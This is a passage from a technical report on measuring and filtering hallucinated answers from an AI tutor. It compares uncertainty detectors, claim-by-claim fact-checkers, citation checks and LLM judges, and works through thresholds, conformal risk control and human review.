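| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 56.8% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.7% | 55.3% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 81.4% |

A SAPLMA probe trained without biomedical questions performed little better than chance on them. Similarly, a probe trained on an AI tutor's history answers might be useless for chemistry, and the school could not tell this from the probe's scores.

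The new probe loses much less accuracy because it removes the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's. If a is the vector for the answer and q the vector for the question, the probe uses

v = a − ((a · q)/|q|²) × q

The idea is that the part along q mostly reflects the question's subject, while the remainder is more informative about whether the answer is correct. Measurements on two of the models fit this explanation, since the part along q shifted most between general and biomedical questions. SINdex still did better on all four models in the unfamiliar subject. Sampling takes more computation per question, but it doesn't rely on a training set that a new subject could differ from.

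Probes also need enough labelled answers. In an efficiency test, Li and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 of them for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 58%, compared with 72% on the same four datasets in the full evaluation. A shortage of training examples probably explains the drop, because perplexity, which needs no training, did better on the small sets than on the full ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because each test set contained only about 20 examples.

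A school that rents a closed model can't read its activations. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, notes that some probes can instead run on a separate open model that reads the finished answer. The probe then uses the open model's activations as it reads the text, not the tutoring model's uncertainty while writing it, so the developer needs to test this setup separately.

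### Which results hold up

Li and colleagues gave every detector the same answers and the same marks, which makes their comparison fairer than one between figures from separate papers. These are the average AUROCs across the 17 datasets:

| Detector | Extra calls | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 58% | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | 5 | 68% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
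| Semantic entropy | 5 | 62% | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 0 | 66% | 73% | 65% | 69% |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 67% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0 | 75% | 78% | 76% | 73% |
| MIND (probe) | 0 | 75% | 76% | 74% | 76% |

The two probes score highest for every model, but Li and colleagues trained them on labelled examples from the same datasets, and the biomedical results show how much that can matter. CCS, a probe whose training objective uses no labels, averaged only 57% to 60%, so access to the model's internals doesn't guarantee a good detector. For a developer with few labelled answers, perplexity and self-evaluation look like the best options, since they did about as well as SelfCheckGPT or better with a fraction of the computation.

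Even this ranking may not hold for larger models. Li and colleagues ran seven of the benchmark's datasets on Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence had an average AUROC of 71% and SelfCheckGPT 64%. On the same datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT did better, with 70% against 68% for stated confidence. Stated confidence may be more reliable in larger models, but results from one larger model are weak evidence for that. All of these models are also much less capable than those behind the leading assistants of 2026.

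The lowest AUROCs that Li and colleagues report may overstate how well the detectors work. None is below 50%, although a detector that guesses at random should score slightly below 50% about half the time.

Several high figures from other papers are lower in this common test. The figure for SelfCheckGPT on CoQA falls from 91% to between 55% and 76%, depending on the model, and the figure for semantic entropy falls from 78% to between 55% and 62%. HaloScope, a 2024 method that reads internal states, falls from a published 84% on SQuAD to between 50% and 62%. Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of some detectors and sampled fewer answers, which may explain part of the decline. On SQuAD, however, semantic entropy did slightly better than its published figure.

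Belikova and Rykov explain why such figures disagree so often. Some datasets contain errors that models made naturally, while others contain errors that researchers planted, and a detector may learn to recognise signs of the planting. Datasets also differ in whether a detector has to judge a whole answer, a single claim or the exact words that are wrong. In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences. SelfCheckGPT's original test used only short biographies written by GPT-3, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would check algebra.

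### When the model repeats a falsehood

A model can give the same false answer consistently, so agreement among its answers does not show that they are true. Suppose a tutor's model has learned that heavier objects always fall faster, even without air resistance. If it repeats this claim in all ten sampled answers, the semantic entropy is 0, SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions, and every token can have a high probability. Taking a hundred samples would not reveal the error if the model kept repeating it.

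Errors of this kind limit any detector based on agreement. Suppose 20% of a tutor's wrong answers are falsehoods that it repeats every time, and a detector ranks every other wrong answer as more suspect than any right one. The repeated falsehoods get the same score as consistent right answers, so the detector can't do better than chance at telling them apart. Its AUROC can't exceed 80% + 20% × 50%, or 90%. Its recall can't exceed 80% unless it also flags the right answers that the tutor gives every time.

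Two datasets in the benchmark show how serious the problem can be. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, which a model may have picked up from its training text. TriviaQA asks ordinary factual questions. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs are:

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | 86% | 67% |
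| Semantic entropy | 73% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 82% | 62% |
| Self-evaluation | 82% | 59% |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 87% | 78% |
| MIND (probe) | 88% | 77% |

Self-evaluation loses the most, 23 points, which we would expect if the model accepts the misconception when it checks its own answer. The probes lose about 10 points. They may detect something the text doesn't show, or they may have learned from the training examples which questions tend to invite a misconception. The datasets also differ in other ways, so misconceptions may not account for the whole gap.

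Kim and colleagues tested for persistent errors by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with various instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions the models originally got wrong, 36% stayed wrong in every variation. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of these persistent errors and 36% of the errors that some variation corrected, so persistence alone did not make errors harder to detect. This is probably because a model can give a different wrong answer each time. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, and comparing them would show that it was guessing.

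When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the models expressed uncertainty in at least one variation for most of the persistent errors. Only 4% of the wrong answers remained wrong in every variation without any expressed uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of those. Detectors that rely on the model's stated confidence did worst on persistent errors, while those that use its internal states did best, but each group contained only a few methods, and results within the groups varied widely.

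By these figures, 100 wrong answers would include about four that the model never corrects or doubts, and the detectors would miss two of those. The detectors would also miss about 23 of the 64 errors that a different phrasing could have corrected. Misses of this second kind are far more common, at least for trivia and models of this size.

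## Checking answers against outside evidence

If a model repeats the same falsehood every time, a detector that measures uncertainty will miss it, but checking the finished answer against a textbook can still catch it. This check requires a source that covers the question and software that interprets the source correctly.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a pupil asks who discovered penicillin, and an AI tutor answers: "Alexander Fleming, an army doctor in the First World War, discovered penicillin in 1928 while working at St Mary's Hospital in London. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1943." According to the school's textbook, Fleming made the discovery at St Mary's in 1928 and shared the 1945 prize. The book has nothing on his war service. A checker would work through the answer like this:

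1. A language model splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1943" becomes "Alexander Fleming shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin in 1943".
2. Software searches the textbook for passages about each claim. This resembles retrieval before answering, but the search starts from the finished claim instead of the pupil's question.
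3. A model compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it undetermined.
4. The software keeps the supported claims and corrects, removes or flags the others.

| Claim | Evidence in the textbook | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | Same year | Supported | Keep |
| He was working at St Mary's Hospital in London | Same hospital | Supported | Keep |
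| He shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin in 1943 | The year is 1945 | Contradicted | Correct the year |
| He was an army doctor in the First World War | None | Undetermined | Search elsewhere, remove or flag |

The fourth claim is true, since Fleming served in the Royal Army Medical Corps. A tutor that must teach only from the textbook should still drop it, but any other tutor could confirm it in an encyclopedia and keep it. If a tutor treated "undetermined" as "false", the pupil would learn that a true statement is wrong. The textbook supports only two of the four claims, although three are true. Belikova and Rykov note that a claim can also match its source and still be false, because the source is wrong.

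A model usually writes the correction, so the software should check the new sentence as well.

Splitting an answer into separate claims is fairly reliable, but it can lose meaning. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 made no sense without their context. Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. For example, "Penicillin was scarce, so doctors recovered it from patients' urine" contains two facts and a causal link between them. A checker that verifies only the facts doesn't test whether scarcity was the reason, which may be the most important part of an explanation for a pupil.

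### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues made claim-by-claim checking a standard way to measure factual accuracy. They had models write short biographies, split each biography into single facts, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for the ChatGPT of the time. Paying people to check one biography cost about $4, so they also built automated versions, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human score.

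That accuracy applies to the average over many biographies, where wrongly approved facts offset wrongly rejected ones. The version that judged individual facts best was often further from the human average, because most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported facts and so didn't cancel out. Errors that cancel out are acceptable when ranking models, but a filter needs to be accurate on each claim.

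Wei and others introduced SAFE in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google and by default searches five times for each claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE and the earlier Wikipedia-based method with its own, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

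| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low partly because it checks claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, the actor Lanny Flaherty's page doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's page does. The figures for BAFE come from its inventors, who tested it on biographies, a subject Wikipedia covers well.

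At BAFE's price, checking 200 explanations a year would cost about $13 per pupil. The seven-minute wait is too long for a live conversation, so the method suits explanations that a developer prepares in advance. Short answers cost less to check and tend to be more accurate. In biographies by GPT-4o, an older model, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

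Later methods are mostly designed to reduce the work of checking an answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to split an answer into claims and judge them all in a single call. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole and examines the parts separately only when a sentence has a complicated structure. With GPT-4o-mini, it needed about 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 125 and 94 for SAFE.

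Wang and colleagues also used a simplified version of their checker to test how much a second search helps. When the first search left part of a sentence undecided, the software wrote a new claim about that part and searched again. The first row below follows from their figures, which imply that the evidence supported about four in five sentences.

| Checker | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
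|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | about 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 16% | 5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search if undecided | 52% | 11% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1, second search if undecided | 71% | 25% | 74.2% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these checkers. The one-search checker is 79% accurate, yet it misses five in six unsupported sentences and is less accurate than approving every sentence would be. The checker that catches the most unsupported sentences has the lowest accuracy because it also flags a quarter of the supported ones. A developer should therefore ask for the figures in the first two columns before buying or building a checker. Giving GPT-4o-mini 20 search results at once instead of ten didn't help. It caught only 11% of unsupported sentences, perhaps because some of the results were irrelevant.

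Harder material needs more thorough checking. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports, including some deliberately planted errors. SAFE, VeriScore and two similar methods were right about 53% to 59% of the time, no better than approving every claim. The paper's own checker reads the whole report for context, retrieves documents, generates follow-up questions about the details and searches again if it finds too little evidence. With GPT-4.1, it was right 83% of the time at $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76%.

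About one in seven claims that the full version approved was still unsupported. Checking an explanation with ten claims this way would cost $11.60. A school might pay that for a lesson that thousands of pupils will read, but not for each reply in a chat.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Software can check whether a source exists much more easily than it can check whether the source supports a claim. To check that a source exists, it looks up the identifier or title in a catalogue and compares the details. *CiteAudit* (2026) matches title, authors, venue and year against scholarly records. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that runs offline on an ordinary laptop and takes seconds.

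A reference can be real even if a checker finds no match for it. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools and found that they misread reference lists, relied on incomplete records and lacked coverage of some publications. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the AI conference ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms when it ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions. People can check more cautiously. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), researchers called a reference hallucinated only if they could find no corresponding work, or if the closest match differed in at least two key details, such as title and authors. This avoids false accusations but lets some invented references through.

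Human reviewers aren't a dependable alternative when nobody asks them to check for fabricated citations. *HALLMARK* reports that a later audit found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, another AI conference, accepted in 2025.

The claim-by-claim procedure can be used to check whether a source supports a claim, with the cited passage as the only evidence. If the penicillin answer cited the textbook for Fleming's war service, the citation would be wrong even though the book exists. In HalluHard, models with web search made this mistake far more often than they invented a reference. The presence of a citation may also be a poor guide to accuracy. In biographies generated by the search engine Perplexity in 2023, Min and colleagues found citations attached to 36% of the supported sentences and 38% of the unsupported ones.

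A source can exist and support the claim but still be a bad choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds a check for whether the source suits the reader's purpose, given its age, authority and study population. The developer of an AI tutor can settle most of this in advance by choosing the books it uses.

### What running code and solving equations can prove

Software can check some answers by calculation. If an AI tutor writes a program, software can run it in an isolated environment and compare its output with known results. For example, the tutor might write a function for the median that sorts a list and returns the middle item. The function passes every test that uses a list of odd length, such as 3, 1, 2, but fails on 1, 2, 3, 4, which has no single middle item and a median of 2.5. Passing a test proves only that the code is right for that input in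 that environment. A developer can test more inputs by generating thousands of random lists and comparing the function's results with those of a slow but trusted program.

A symbolic solver can check algebra by applying exact rules. If a tutor claims that x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, substituting them proves that both are solutions. To check that none are missing, the software should also solve the equation and compare the complete sets of solutions. To check that two expressions are equal, the solver subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Simplifying can drop conditions, as when (x² − 1)/(x − 1) becomes x + 1 even though the original expression is undefined at x = 1. The solver may also be unable to determine whether complicated expressions are equal.

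The solver also needs a correct statement of the problem. If a language model translates "five less than twice a number" as 5 − 2x instead of 2x − 5, the solver will prove a result about the wrong expression.

A correct result can come with a wrong explanation. An AI tutor might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, leaving 1/4. A solver that checks each line would pass this, because 16/64 does equal 1/4. But a pupil who uses the same method on 13/34 will also get 1/4, which is wrong. One remedy is to test the method itself on several other fractions. If the explanation can't be turned into a calculation, a person or a language model has to check it.

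### A second language model as judge

A language model can check explanations that no solver can, and it is more accurate when given evidence than when relying on memory. In 2023, Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check facts in biographies written by an older model, InstructGPT. When ChatGPT had no evidence, the estimated share of supported facts was 82%, while people had found 42.5%. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, the estimate fell to 47.6%.

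Newer judges still make mistakes even when they have the evidence. *DocScope* (2026), a test of how models answer questions about long documents, compared judges' verdicts on factual consistency against human labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each disagreed with the labels in about 9% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well at about a fortieth of the price, so a school may not need to pay for the most expensive judge. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, since the annotators didn't always agree.

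A judge's errors matter most when they match the tutor's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Suppose a tutor gets 100 questions wrong and a judge, working from memory, would get 50 of those wrong too. At the 60% rate, the judge would approve 30 of the tutor's errors, compared with about 17 if the choices were random.

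Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company or were more accurate, even if the accurate models came from different companies. Choosing a judge from another provider therefore helps only a little. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour any model that resembles them, not only those in their own family, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

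Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

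independent judges. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. Choosing the better response isn't the same as checking a fact, so the correlation may differ for a tutor. Still, three approving judges shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

Shared errors between a judge model and the AI tutor it checks matter less when the judge reads evidence. If both have learned that heavier objects always fall faster, the judge can still find the sentence in a physics textbook that contradicts the tutor. It may misread that sentence, but it no longer has to recall the right answer.

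### Testing the judge against human labels

A developer can measure a judge's reliability on a few hundred claims that people have labelled. The sample needs plenty of wrong claims, because a random sample from a good tutor might contain only two or three. If the judge flags 170 of 200 wrong claims and 10 of 200 correct ones, its recall is 85% (95% interval about 79% to 89%) and its false alarm rate is 5% (95% interval about 3% to 9%). Where possible, the wrong claims should be errors the tutor really made, since planted errors won't show which errors the two models share.

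The human labels need checking as well. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to verify claims from reports in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 61% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successively better AI checkers, and after three rounds they were right on 91%. Part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The specialists didn't simply defer to the checkers, since they usually kept their own verdict when they had been right and a checker was wrong. A developer can have people label difficult claims without help first, then use the checker's evidence to reconsider their labels wherever its verdict differs.

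These measurements apply to one judge checking one tutor. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each such pair separately, so a developer who replaces either model has to repeat the test. The judge's scores can also vary between runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two scorings of the same model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points, and the uncertainty was large enough to account for the 2.7-point improvement the researchers had first measured. They confirmed the improvement only when they scored both models on the same 190 prompts in a single session.

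## Setting thresholds and combining checks

To use a detector's scores to filter answers, a developer has to choose the threshold at which the software blocks an answer and decide what the pupil gets instead. The residual error rate, the share of wrong answers among those that pass, depends on the detector and on how often the tutor was wrong before filtering.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose an AI tutor gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. At the chosen threshold, its detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Blocking every flagged answer removes 160 wrong answers and 980 right ones. Of the 8,860 answers that remain, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.45%, below the 0.6% limit worked out earlier. However, only 14% of the blocked answers are wrong.

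The same detector gives very different results for a worse or a better tutor:

| Error rate before filtering | Wrong answers blocked | Right answers blocked | Wrong answers passed | Error rate after filtering | Share of blocked answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 of 7,600 | 5.3% | 67% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 40 of 8,860 | 0.45% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 2 of 8,993 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

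A filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by (1 − recall)/(1 − false alarm rate). Here this factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, whatever the tutor's initial error rate. The filter can therefore keep a tutor within the 0.6% limit only if the tutor errs on no more than about 2.6% of questions. A tutor that errs on 0.1% of questions meets the limit without a filter, and adding this one would block about 125 right answers for every error it stopped.

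### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the developer adds a judge model that checks the answers the detector passed. If the judge catches 80% of the 40 remaining errors, 8 are left. If it shares the detector's blind spots and catches only 20% of them, 32 are left. Testing the judge by itself on all 200 errors wouldn't reveal the difference:

| | Caught by the judge, of the 160 errors the detector caught | Caught by the judge, of the 40 errors the detector missed | Judge's recall on all 200 | Errors left |
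|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 128 | 32 | 80% | 8 |
| Shared blind spots | 152 | 8 | 80% | 32 |

Multiplying the two miss rates (20% × 20% = 4%, or 8 of 200 errors) gives the correct joint miss rate only if the misses are independent. To test this, the developer has to run both checks on the same labelled errors and count those that both miss. A sample of 200 errors is enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 16%, since 8 joint misses give a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, and 32 give 12% to 22%.

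The judge also blocks right answers. If it flags 10% of the right answers that the detector passed, pupils lose another 882. If the judge shares the detector's blind spots, it stops only 8 errors and lowers the residual error rate from 0.45% to 0.40%.

Language models used as judges often fail together. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those. People disagree about many of the items, so joint failures may be rarer on plain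 questions of fact.

Choosing a judge with a different design doesn't necessarily help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. The tasks included marking chemistry answers and learners' essays. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending only Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The arrangement still saves money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

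Weaker models can have more independent errors, but adding one as a judge is of little use if it is often wrong. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Even so, a vote among all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for three leading models alone.

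Giving the second check different evidence looks more promising. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that saw the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at least 77.5%, while those without it reached at most 58.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. However, these figures don't measure how often both checks fail together.

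### Placing the threshold

A stricter threshold stops more errors and blocks more good answers, so the best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Say that a blocked good answer costs 1 point. The table compares four thresholds for the detector in the running example, assuming bell-shaped scores, at two possible costs for an error that reaches a pupil:

| Right answers flagged | Errors passed | Good answers blocked | Error rate after filtering | Total cost at 10 points per error | Total cost at 100 points per error |
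|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 0 | 2.00% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 116 | 98 | 1.18% | 1,258 | 11,698 |
| 5% | 63 | 490 | 0.67% | 1,120 | 6,790 |
| 10% | 40 | 980 | 0.45% | 1,380 | 4,980 |
| 20% | 20 | 1,960 | 0.25% | 2,160 | 3,960 |

If an error carries a penalty of 10 points, the one of these settings with the lowest total penalty flags 5% of right answers. If an error carries 100 points, the setting with the lowest total flags 20%. But the 5% setting leaves an error rate of 0.67%, which is over the school's limit. A school that chose the 10-point penalty has to accept the higher total penalty of a stricter threshold or admit that its limit is inconsistent with its estimate of the harm.

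Human review adds a third option to passing or blocking an answer. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, the expected loss from passing it is p × the loss from an error. The expected loss from blocking it is (1 − p) × the loss from withholding a good answer. The loss from reviewing it is the reviewer's time, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. If these three losses are 10, 1 and 0.5 points, the tutor should pass answers below p = 5%, send those between 5% and 50% for review, and block the rest. Without a reviewer, the cut-off between passing and blocking would be 1/11, or about 9%, which is also the break-even point for a test penalty of 10 points per error.

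These cut-offs work only if the detector's scores are calibrated, and raw confidence scores often aren't. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, trained a small language model to grade short answers and found that it could be about 99% confident even in wrong grades. They corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each grade's probability by a constant T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible grades, a T of 1.8 turns 99% confidence into 93%. They chose T using held-out answers. On an engineering dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The best T differed between datasets, so a developer can't simply copy one chosen for another dataset. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) similarly advises setting the threshold relative to the range of confidence that the model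 reports.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a threshold from held-out answers that people have already marked, so that the expected error stays below a chosen level. In conformal risk control, the software starts by blocking everything and gradually loosens the threshold. It keeps the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers passed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of held-out answers and α is the chosen level. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is an error that passes. With 1,000 held-out answers and a level of 0.5%, the threshold may pass at most four wrong ones, since 5/1,001 is just under 0.5%. With fewer than 199 held-out answers, no threshold qualifies, even if it passes no errors at all.

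The result is a bound on the chance that the next question produces a wrong answer that gets through. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) explains that the bound holds on average over possible held-out samples and new cases, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose. The bound also requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. In practice, future questions have to resemble the held-out ones.

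This bound limits errors per question asked, not per answer shown. If a filter passes only 2,000 of 10,000 answers, a level of 0.5% allows 50 errors, or 2.5% of the answers pupils see. Controlling the residual error rate directly is harder, because tightening the threshold can raise it. For example, if 100 passed answers include one error and a stricter threshold blocks 50 of the correct ones, the rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

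The loosest threshold that meets the target on held-out data may have met it by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which a threshold chosen this way fails to meet the target on new cases, even though they come from the same distribution. Their method starts from a stricter threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it only by a limited amount.

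Kotte (2026), an independent researcher, tested such guarantees in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, using six open models and eight datasets, with tasks such as answering trivia questions and extracting names from text. He set each threshold on 60% of a dataset and tested it on the other 40%. The guarantee allowed at most a 10% chance that the error rate among passed outputs would exceed the target. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, detector score and target, between 51 and 80 qualified for the guarantee, depending on the statistical bound used. None of those exceeded its target error rate in the test.

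Most combinations failed to qualify because the models were wrong too often. Even a perfect detector, which blocks only wrong answers, has to block at least

(initial error rate − target)/(1 − target)

of all answers. A model that errs 24% of the time has to abstain on at least 15.6% of questions to reach 10%. For the tutor, going from 2% to 0.6% requires blocking at least 1.4% of answers, whereas the filter in the running example blocks 11.4%, mostly through false alarms. A better detector could close much of that gap, but merging several scores into one achieved little in Kotte's tests. It raised AUROC by an average of 0.4 percentage points and didn't certify any combination that a single score had failed to certify.

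The guarantees failed when Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, though this was a severe test because the models erred on at least 40% of the new material. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this. A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 transfers, but it required the correct answer to every question, including those it had blocked, and a school would rarely have those answers.

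Smaller changes can also invalidate a threshold. The tutor in an earlier example got 15% of proofs wrong. If a class moved on to proofs, the filter in the running example would leave an error rate of 3.8%, even if the detector worked as well as before. Replacing the model can have a similar effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a conformal method to delete doubtful claims from answers. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a small Qwen model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

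Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the results again fell short of the target. Including enough false claims in the held-out data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Their usual measure counted an empty answer as correct, so they recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty. A developer who uses a conformal threshold should do the same, and should set the threshold again whenever the model, the subject or the pupils change.

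### What to do with a blocked answer

The 1,140 blocked answers in the running example still leave pupils waiting for a reply. The tutor can abstain, try again, ask a person or fall back to a simpler system. The table shows what each choice might do to the error rate:

| After a block | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate | Questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 8,860 | 40 | 0.45% | 1,140 |
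| Retry once, then abstain | 9,774 | 72 | 0.74% | 226 |
| Ask a teacher who catches 90% of the errors | 10,000 | 56 | 0.56% | 0 |
| Show a stored explanation if there is one | 9,430 | 40 | 0.42% | 570 |

Abstaining is the simplest choice, but in this example 86% of the pupils it turns away would have received a right answer.

Retrying recovers most of those answers but takes the tutor over its 0.6% limit. If new attempts at the blocked questions are wrong as often as the old ones (14%) and the detector again misses 20% of errors, as assumed in the table, another 32 errors get through. Each further retry adds another chance for an error to get through, so developers should measure the error rate with retries switched on.

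Retries are more useful when the check identifies a specific fault. Chakraborty and colleagues describe Agent-Driver, which uses a language model to plan a car's path and has the model revise the path if the software predicts a collision. A short study found no invalid outputs after this step, but a car in traffic may not have time for many revisions.

A simpler fallback can do less than the main system but is easier to test. A tutor might show an explanation that a teacher has already written, and a vehicle might slow down and stop. The table assumes that teachers have written correct explanations for half of the blocked questions. The fallback also has to work when the main system fails. If the tutor blocked an answer because its search found the wrong textbook page, showing that page to the pupil won't help.

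Asking a person suits grading, where every answer needs a mark. In one of Raikote and colleagues' tests on engineering answers, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share graded automatically from 90.3% to 44.6%. Teachers would have had to grade the other 55%. Agreement with human grades among the automatically graded answers rose from 0.67 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used the dataset's own grades in place of teachers, so the results don't account for reviewers' mistakes or fatigue.

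Referrals should also be spread fairly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts whether students will answer a question correctly. Referring the most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The referral rate ranged from 16% to 23% across four ability groups, and predictions about the weakest students were referred less often than those about other students. If a tutor's filter instead blocked mainly the answers meant for weaker students, those students would wait longest for help.

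### Reviewer fatigue

At two minutes per answer, reviewing 1,140 blocked answers takes 38 hours, and about six in seven of those answers are right. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may begin to approve answers without reading them closely. If the reviewer misses 30% of the 160 blocked errors, 48 of them reach pupils. Adding the 40 that the detector missed gives 88 errors in 10,000 answers, or 0.88%. To keep the rate within 0.6%, the reviewer can miss no more than one in eight of the blocked errors.

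A stricter threshold can let more errors through. Flagging 20% of right answers instead of 10% cuts the errors the detector misses from 40 to 20, but it lengthens the review queue to 2,140 answers, or 71 hours of work. If the longer queue raises the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 25%, the total errors that get through rise from 56 to 65.

Fatigue also changes whether review is worthwhile. Under the penalties used earlier (10 points for an error, 1 for a lost good answer and 0.5 for a review), sending an answer to a reviewer who misses half of the errors always loses more points on average than the better of passing it and blocking it.

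A developer can measure a reviewer's miss rate in the same way as a grader's, by planting wrong answers in the queue at different times of day and after different lengths of work. If the reviewer misses more of them after an hour of work, shorter shifts may help more than a better detector.

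## Testing and filtering AI used in education

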